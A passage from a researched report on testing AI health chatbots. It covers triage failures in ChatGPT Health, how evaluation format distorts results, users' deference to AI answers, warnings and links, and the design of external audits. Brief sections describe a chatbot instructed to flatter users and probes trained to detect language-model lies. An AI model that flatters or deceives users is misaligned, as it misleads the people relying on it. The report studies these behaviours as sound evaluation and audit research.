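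The product was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale. Where only one level was right, it was correct in 93 percent of answers to cases that could wait weeks and 77 percent of answers to cases that needed a doctor within two days. It sent 83 of 128 minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily, but none to an emergency department. In 33 of the 64 answers to emergencies, or 52 percent, it advised less urgent care than the case required.

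The 64 answers came from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 15 of 16 answers when given symptoms alone and in 13 of 16 when also given test results. The other five failures came from the ketoacidosis vignette with lab results. When the same patient gave only symptoms, the product sent him to the emergency department every time.

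These results are strong evidence of a fault in how the product handled one asthma case and much weaker evidence about emergencies in general. The sixteen versions of that case changed the patient's race or sex but described the same asthma attack, so they don't count as sixteen separate emergencies. In a separate check, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health caught all of them in 128 answers. Including those answers in the main set would have made the under-triage rate 33 of 192, or 17 percent. The press release said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, and many readers will have taken that to mean half of all emergencies.

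The asthma failure is still worrying because ChatGPT Health flagged a danger sign and then discounted it. The patient was wheezing after four uses of his rescue inhaler, and in one version his blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and blow off carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassurance. It also sometimes called ketoacidosis early or mild and recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition.

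The man with the swollen calf resembles one of this study's examples, a suspected deep vein clot. Ramaswamy and colleagues call it an "edge" case because two neighbouring levels of urgency are both reasonable. ChatGPT Health did well on edge cases overall, with only 3 of 480 answers below the lowest safe level. But when both a doctor within two days and the emergency department were acceptable, it chose the slower option 73 percent of the time. When a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or sometimes a false alarm, was added, the share of edge-case answers that shifted rose from 3 to 13 percent, so the man may get a slightly different answer if he mentions that his brother-in-law isn't worried. Slightly more than half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the acceptable range.

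### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared inconsistently. In one vignette, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when he described only his feelings, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk.

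They then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 scenarios in this part of the study, and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought about a method than for patients who had, the reverse of what a clinician would want.

In the pills vignette, the answers without a banner still told the patient to see a professional within a day or two. However, someone in a crisis may not read three paragraphs, and a banner with a phone number is useful even if they don't. The platform adds the banner, so a researcher who tested only the underlying model could not have found the fault.

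### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney suspected that the test itself had produced many of the emergency failures. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and pick a letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first. People don't talk to a chatbot that way. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the group reran the 60 vignettes on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only one of the 16 variants of each. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region.

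The researchers ran each case in four formats, combining two ways of wording the question with two ways of answering it. An AI rewrote the cases as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letter choices. The results for the four emergency vignettes were as follows.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
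|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | A single letter | 21% |

The medical facts were the same in every row, but the highest rate was three times the lowest. Citing a single row could therefore mislead, whether a company used the first to defend its product or someone used the third for an alarming headline.

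Most of the difference came from free-text answers that advised same-day care, which has no level on the four-level scale. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The scale goes from "within 24 to 48 hours" straight to "now", so the judges scored much of this advice as under-triage. They put every free-text answer that they marked as too slow at the 24-to-48-hour level.

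The judges also disagreed with each other. With the original wording and free-text answers, one judge counted one of six ketoacidosis answers as sending the patient to the emergency department, and the other counted five of six. A physician who reviewed a sample of difficult answers from across the study rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe and often disagreed with the benchmark's own standard. In particular, the physician didn't think the asthma patient necessarily had to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. Testing an AI can't resolve this disagreement between doctors about the right answer.

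Format doesn't explain everything, though. With the original prompt and the asthma patient's test results included, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, given the same prompt, under-triaged that vignette in 13 of 16 variants, including the one that the Australian group used. The scale and instructions were identical, so the difference must lie mainly in the product, which ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and may have had hidden instructions. All the systems did poorly on the asthma case when it included only symptoms. The six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and they did no better in any other format.

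Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged only one of the four vignettes in the variant they used. This is a fair like-for-like comparison, but the variant happens to make the product look better because it includes the only one of 16 symptom-only asthma answers that ChatGPT Health got right.

The direction of the format effect isn't stable either. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, the same researchers found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers first concluded that models perform better in natural conversation, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication pointed the other way. Their more modest conclusion,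 that a result from a single format shouldn't be used to estimate how a product performs in use, is hard to dispute.

Even the free-text answers were only the first replies in a conversation. About 60 percent of them made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37 percent asked at least one question. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users give less complete information than a vignette contains, so real performance is unlikely to be better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can also answer the chatbot's questions. Either could be right, since neither group tested this. Fraile Navarro's group recommends a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and the patient's answers are scripted in advance.

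### Breathing problems and newer models

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided several of these problems. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 150 questions about breathing and lung disease through the ordinary consumer websites. Two thirds of the questions came from real patient enquiries. The chatbots answered in free text, and two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot each came from. A third settled serious disagreements. The scale had five levels, including one for same-day care.

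Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 treated 4 of them (8 percent) as less urgent than they were, Gemini 8 (16 percent) and Grok 11 (22 percent). Over all 150 questions, the physicians found major safety errors in 3 percent of ChatGPT's answers, 6 percent of Gemini's and 10 percent of Grok's, including false reassurance and unsafe advice about medicines or oxygen. Across the three chatbots, 88 to 96 percent of answers to low-risk questions were clinically acceptable, compared with 58 to 78 percent of answers to emergencies. A single average would have hidden that a chatbot can explain chronic cough well and still be unreliable on sudden breathlessness.

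ChatGPT-5.5's 8 percent and ChatGPT Health's 52 percent don't show that OpenAI fixed the problem in six months, because the two tests used different products, questions and scales. ChatGPT-5.5 was tested on only 50 emergencies, so its true rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. The prompt asked for "clear and concise" answers, which may have led the chatbots to leave out some warnings, and chatbots that asked for more information could not get a reply. Still, three products from three companies each sent some people with emergencies to slower care. This supports the stronger claim, that unverified products carry too much risk, better than a high rate in one product on one asthma case does.

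### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI had itself tested how its models handle emergencies. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) describes its benchmark for health answers, which contains 5,000 conversations and scoring criteria written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. A typical criterion might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for a dangerous dose. An AI grades each answer against the criteria, and OpenAI compared the AI's grades with physicians' judgements. OpenAI also released the benchmark, so anyone can inspect the criteria and run it on a model, which is more than most companies offer.

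A HealthBench score is the share of available points a model earns. When the benchmark launched in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 percent and GPT-4o, then widely used, scored 32 percent. These scores don't show how often the models gave dangerous advice, since o3 might have lost most of its missing points by leaving out useful details. Emergencies are one of the benchmark's themes, but ChatGPT Health still had trouble with the asthma attack. A developer could raise its average score by improving thousands of ordinary answers without fixing the one that sends a man with failing lungs to a clinic two days later.

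In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million users a week, the first figure amounts to over a million people. OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, the other 9 percent isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

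These figures are valuable because no outsider could have produced them. A tester with black-box access can simulate users in distress but can't count how many real ones there are. OpenAI was also open about how uncertain the grading was, reporting that clinicians who judged the same answers agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But OpenAI defined good behaviour, chose the test conversations, built the automatic grader and decided which results to release. A stricter definition might have lowered the 91 percent figure, and readers can't tell by how much.

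Neither set of figures revealed the problem with the banner. Mount Sinai's researchers found it when they changed one irrelevant detail and the banner disappeared. OpenAI may have run similar tests without publishing them, but a user deciding whether to rely on the product couldn't have known whether it had.

### Right once and right every time

In most tests, a model gets each question once, and its score is the share it answers correctly. The man with the calf gets a single answer, and another person with the same symptoms may get a different one. Google researchers tried to measure this unreliability directly in *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), putting 544 questions to 18 models. People find the questions easy. Typical ones ask how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colours certain letters in a neon sign are.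 The questions come in families of four close variants.

The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. When one success was enough, all five scored 100 percent. Across the 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. A company can therefore truthfully describe the same model as perfect, 97 percent accurate, or wrong about one family of easy questions in seven, depending on the measure.

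The exam provides little direct evidence about health advice. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much more on text than on pictures. The method is useful because other testers can apply it to questions with more at stake.

Xiao and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, asking each chatbot every question again about a week later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent advice for 94 percent of the questions, Gemini for 89 percent and Grok for 85 percent. The two answers contradicted each other outright on one question for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. The researchers couldn't tell whether chance or an update was responsible, since the companies can change the product without telling anyone.

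ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round and 20 in the second. The study's agreement statistics imply that about 15 questions got an unacceptable answer both times, so a patient who received an unacceptable answer and asked again would usually have received another. Recurring faults like these are easier for testers to find and fix than faults that appear only rarely.

### From bad answers to harm

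A small test can disprove a company's claim even when it can't measure how often the product fails. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct people to the crisis line in high-risk situations. One vignette in which the crisis-line banner never appeared shows that it didn't always do so, and OpenAI can fix the fault without knowing how many real users it affected. The same is true of the wrong advice on flight refunds and the satirical radio segment. Outsiders have been good at finding faults like these, often with only an account and a list of questions.

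Tests can also show whether a product is improving if somebody repeats them with the same questions and grading, as Oumi did. The BBC graded both of its rounds similarly but changed the questions, so its comparison is weaker. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over a year. In health, the products have changed faster than the studies. Xiao and colleagues' results were four months old when they were published in November 2026. OpenAI rolled out a feature called Health in ChatGPT in July, as CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports, so the January findings may no longer describe what users see. Mount Sinai's team plans to test updated versions, but until someone does, the public can't tell whether the asthma answer is still wrong.

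None of these tests followed a person who acted on an answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues used patient cases they had written themselves, and Xiao and colleagues say they didn't measure what patients understood, what they did or what happened to them. Multiplying the 52 percent by 40 million daily users wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because nearly all of those users are asking about something other than an emergency. To estimate the harm, a researcher would need to know how many users ask for help during an asthma attack, how they describe it, how many follow the advice, and what they would have done without it. OpenAI's records could help with the first two questions, but answering the others would require following real people.

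No one tested a telephone nurse, a search engine or a relative on the same 60 vignettes, so the studies don't show whether ChatGPT Health was more dangerous than the alternatives. When someone needs care immediately, advice to see a doctor within two days might still help if they would otherwise have stayed at home, but it could be fatal if they would otherwise have gone at once.

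## Whether users can check the answers themselves

A wrong answer does little harm if the user notices it in time. Companies rely on this when they warn that AI can make mistakes or put links under an answer, and Google argued it in the German case over its search summaries. Experiments can test whether users do notice errors. Users may not try to check, may not know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one, or may open the linked page and find that it doesn't support the answer.

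### People with a chatbot and a medical problem

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind chatbots. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named every condition they thought relevant. One scenario was a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, which is also the risk for the man with the swollen calf. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

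The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35 percent of their responses. The paper's odds ratio implies that people without a chatbot did so in a little under half of theirs. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often, around 43 percent of the time. Only an exact match counted, so people who would have called an ambulance when they only needed to get themselves to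 hospital were marked wrong. The chatbots didn't make decisions about care worse, but they didn't improve on a search engine, though a company that had tested only the models would have expected an improvement.

Part of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition 66 to 73 percent of the time in conversation, compared with 91 to 99 percent when they had the whole text. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and in 7 of those 16 the person added more symptoms later.

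The larger loss came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition, when people still left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of those suggestions were right. Only slightly more of the conditions in people's final answers were right, at 39 percent, so someone who picked at random from the model's suggestions would have done nearly as well.

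Bean and colleagues saw some users steer conversations away from a model's errors, and one apparently held back a detail to test the model's suggestions with it later. But two others described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, and one was advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Lying down in a dark room is ordinary advice for a headache, so a layperson would have had little reason to doubt it.

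Companies could test for such problems more cheaply by having a second model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' success on a given scenario also didn't predict real people's success on it.

### Wrong answers that anyone could check

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used short reasoning puzzles whose answers people can check without training. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. They can find the mistake by adding the two prices, since a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

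Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven puzzles, and most of the people had a chatbot they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 percent of the time and wrong answers 80 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

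The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. People solved 46 percent of the puzzles without AI. With AI, they solved 71 percent when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 32 percent when it was set to answer wrongly. Those averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected results only when people opened it, every 100 consultations in which it answered wrongly led to about 27 fewer correct answers.

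The same figures partly support trusting the chatbot. A chatbot set to answer correctly raised people's scores by 25 points, and one set to answer wrongly lowered them by 14. If people responded to other chatbots in the same way, any that was right more than about 36 percent of the time would raise the average score. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. However, an average score gives trivial and dangerous mistakes the same weight.

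In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but had no clear effect on how readily they followed wrong answers. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 percent. But they still solved fewer of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong (46 percent) than of those they worked on without it (64 percent). Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. The man with the calf has a stronger incentive than 20 cents, but he won't learn before Monday that he made the wrong choice.

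People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often in the first experiment, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked, so that nobody could explain trust in it as sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy fell from 27 percent without the AI to 9 percent with it, and willingness to admit ignorance fell from 44 to 3 percent. Paying people raised the figures with AI only to 16 and 8 percent. The drop in willingness to admit ignorance may matter more for safety, since someone who admits he doesn't know whether the problem with his leg is dangerous has a reason to call a doctor.

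### What warnings do

Explicit medical disclaimers seem to have become rarer in AI models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers with a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3 percent for the only 2022 model to 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies, where users most need them, and 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment.

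Advice to see a doctor is probably more useful than a disclaimer, but Sharma and colleagues didn't count it. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues used an AI to count both in 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. About 11 percent of the answers contained a disclaimer and 85 percent recommended consulting a professional, a figure that rose to 95 percent when the question seemed to come from a patient or relative. Human coders who read a sample found such recommendations somewhat less often than the AI did. Twenty-one models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91 percent.

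The two studies asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently, so they don't show that disclaimers are returning. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 81 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in at most 24 percent of the same model's answers, whatever kind of person was asking. Both groups also queried the models directly rather than through the consumer apps, which may display their own notices.

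A warning about AI errors can change users' behaviour in the right conditions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI made suggestions, some of them systematically wrong. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time did more to reduce their reliance on its wrong suggestions than telling them that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the last experiment, the warning helped somewhat, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked unaided.

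In that task, people could look at the cells and judge for themselves. Warnings seem to do less when users have nothing to compare the answer with. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label or a plain statement that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a warning about its flattery, with or without a description of the harm that flattery can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

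*The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out another weakness of standing notices, which is that the same wording often appears with many different kinds of answer. If the man sees the same notice under the date of a cathedral and under the advice about his calf, it gives him no reason to be more careful with the advice.

### Links under the answer

A link may be more useful than a notice because it lets the user check a particular claim, but people rarely click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 12,593 searches that produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent, compared with 15 percent on pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with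 a summary and 16 percent of pages without one.

The 1 percent figure doesn't measure how often people check answers that matter to them. Most searches are probably not worth checking, and the figure leaves out anyone who checked by searching again. Some people who clicked may have wanted to read more rather than check the summary. Google also shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, so the summaries may not explain the whole difference between 8 and 15 percent. Still, people follow the links on only one visit in a hundred, so they can't be catching many errors that way.

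The few who click may not be able to check the answer properly either, since in Oumi's later test more than half of Google's accurate summaries were not grounded in their sources. Readers could reject a true answer because the linked page doesn't mention it or, if they only skim the page, trust a false answer because the page is on the right subject.

### People who check before they send

People put more effort into checking AI output when they will have to answer for the result. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 owners and employees of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The interviewees rarely found drafting difficult, but making a draft good enough to defend to a client was harder. At one Kenyan law firm, a librarian checks with the official gazette and the government printers whether legislation has changed, and a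 partner tells staff to treat AI output only as a starting point. A financial consultant gives three AI tools the same prompt and compares the answers, though this helps less if the tools tend to make the same mistakes.

Even users who were willing to check answers had trouble doing so. A sales manager found that the links in AI answers led to error pages, and had to look for real sources for claims that seemed correct. A trainer in the power industry warned that outside your own field "you cannot review it, you cannot check". One legal professional challenged an answer, received a different version and wondered which to believe.

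These interviews show how people check AI answers, but not how many people do. Abdulhamid and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, recruited only people who used AI for work at least three times a week, and relied mainly on what participants said about their own habits. The interviews took place from July to October 2023, when the tools were much worse at finding current information.

Professional knowledge may explain why some users do much better with AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 percent of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with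 none of those without one. Medical students probably know better than most of the people in Bean's trial which symptoms to mention and which suggestions make sense. But they could also have scored well by simply accepting a good model's answers, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when the chatbot was right. Researchers would have to plant wrong answers to find out whether the students were checking.

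### From the laboratory to daily use

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over directly to today's products. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and a newer chatbot that asks more questions might recover some of the details that people leave out. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it's unclear whether real users would benefit. Their participants also worked from written scenarios instead of their own symptoms. A man with a sore calf can press it and report what he feels, but he may also be frightened or want to hear that he can wait to get care.

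Shaw and Nave made checking harder by planting the mistake that people were already inclined to make. A bizarre answer would probably have fooled fewer participants. Each participant also took part in only one session, while regular users may learn over months where a chatbot is unreliable. They are less likely to learn this for rare medical problems, because few people ask about a possible blood clot often enough.

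Shaw and Nave's chatbot was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a good product would be on easy questions. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always works. A user who checks every answer will find a mistake every four minutes on average if half the answers are wrong, but only every hour and forty minutes if one in fifty is wrong. Most people would give up well before then, and for most questions that would be sensible. So a company that makes its product more accurate can't assume that users will keep catching the same share of the remaining errors.

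## How an audit of a deployed product would be done

Users miss many of a product's errors, so somebody else has to look for them. An auditor checks a product or a company's claims against a stated standard and reports a finding. Suppose an auditor examines a health assistant that has a million conversations a day, including one with the man with the swollen calf. The figures are imaginary, but an auditor could use the same methods on a real assistant.

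### Choosing the claim and ranking the failures

The company's claim that its assistant is safe is too vague to test, so the auditor picks a narrower one, "the assistant sends emergencies to emergency care", and defines its terms. An emergency might be any conversation in which at least two of three doctors, reading only what the user typed, would have sent the user to an emergency department at once. The assistant "sends" someone there only if the user can see that advice without pressing a button. The auditor should judge whole conversations instead of first replies, since the assistant may reasonably ask a question before it gives advice.

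The claim also needs limits. For example, the assistant might be allowed to give slower advice in at most 1 emergency in 100. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because an assistant could avoid missing any emergency by sending everybody to hospital. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would send nearly 10,000 people a day to hospital unnecessarily if they all followed the advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be able to define such criteria themselves, rather than only validate the ones a company prefers.

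Before reading any answers, the auditor ranks the possible failures by severity. The worst is telling somebody with a life-threatening condition to stay at home. Telling them to see a doctor within a few days is less bad, and telling them to see one the same day is less bad still, although for some conditions even that would be too late. The mildest failure is sending somebody with a minor complaint to hospital. Each level of severity should have its own limit, perhaps 1 emergency in 1,000 for "stay at home", because an average failure rate could hide the deadly failures.

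### Getting access to the product and its records

An auditor with an ordinary account has only black-box access. They can test the product with invented emergencies, but they cannot learn how often real users describe emergencies or what words they use.

Many companies also offer an API, which lets a program send thousands of questions quickly. But an API often gives access to the model without the app's hidden instructions, search tool and screen design, so the results may not apply to the app. For this audit, the company would have to let the auditor's program send questions quickly to the complete live product.

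Gray-box access adds some signals from inside the system, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question).

White-box access may not show an auditor what people ask the assistant, so the health audit also needs records: a sample of real conversations; a log of the model version, instructions, search results and filters behind each answer; and a dated list of changes. The conversations are private, so the auditor might read them on the company's premises with the names removed. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

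Genuine records can still mislead if they are incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked thousands of web addresses and found 74 readings that stopped exactly at its tool's size limit. Nobody had tampered with these readings, but they might have been incomplete. Similarly, a chat log that keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each answer would miss any warning after that point. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want the makers of every important record to state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what they excluded and why. In the health audit, the exclusions might include conversations that users had deleted, which could well be the most sensitive ones.

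The auditor can also check that the log is complete by holding 100 conversations from ordinary accounts and later looking for them in the log. If the log were missing a random 5 percent of conversations, the chance of finding all 100 would be less than 1 percent.

### What more access buys

Companies resist giving access because of trade secrets and privacy, so it helps to know how much an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make (data) and how large it was (compute).

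One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The probe audited small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, using 4 to 100 queries for each estimate. More queries reduced the average error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More access helped little because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor could already see.

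Another task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries were used. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose by 0.08 on average when it was also given the raw number behind each prediction. The internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

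For the last task, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one layer, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

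The emergency claim, like the fairness gap, is about outputs, so the health auditor should probably ask for more conversations before asking for the model's internals. Internals may be more useful for confirming that the company has supplied the real product.

These results are a rough guide at best. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features each and learned from artificial data. The main charts show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, which overstates how well an auditor would do. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers when they trained the probes, and a real auditor often won't. But a better method than these probes might achieve more with the same resources.

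### Drawing the sample

Suppose the auditor grades *n* independent answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. After 30,000 answers without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures a day in a product that handles a million conversations daily.

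Answers to related questions provide less evidence than answers to unrelated ones. The study of ChatGPT Health, for example, drew its 64 emergency answers from four cases with 16 versions each. If the results within a case have a correlation ρ, the auditor divides the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per case. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, and the 64 answers provide about as much evidence as 7.5 independent ones. Even if all 64 had been right, the failure rate could have been as high as 33 percent, compared with under 5 percent for 64 unrelated cases.

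Emergencies are rare, so a purely random sample would waste most of the graders' time. Suppose about 6,000 of the million daily conversations describe an emergency. A random sample of 8,000 would contain about 48 emergencies, too few to distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one.

It is better for the auditor to sample conversations by risk. A simple program first puts conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain, breathlessness or one swollen leg into a high-risk group, and the rest into a low-risk group. Suppose the high-risk group contains 20,000 conversations a day and the low-risk group 980,000. The auditor draws 4,000 from each and weights the results by group size. The sample should include the low-risk group because the program will miss emergencies that people describe in unusual words, and the assistant may miss the same ones.

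Some emergencies are so rare that even this sample may contain none. The auditor can write test cases for them, with prepared replies in case the assistant asks a question. The auditor should report these results separately from the failure rate.

### Grading the answers

Two doctors would read each conversation as it appeared on the screen, without knowing each other's verdict, and a third would settle disagreements. At three minutes per reading, 8,000 conversations would take the first two about 800 hours between them. Konrad and colleagues want evaluators to report disagreements instead of averaging them away. The auditor could do this by giving two failure rates, one based on the stricter doctor's verdicts and one on the more lenient doctor's.

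An AI grader is much cheaper but makes mistakes, and the auditor has to measure them against the doctors' verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The true failure rate is then

(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flags 5 percent of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The formula gives a rate of bad answers of 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, 23 are bad, and the grader flags about 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 977 good ones, so more than half of its flags are false.

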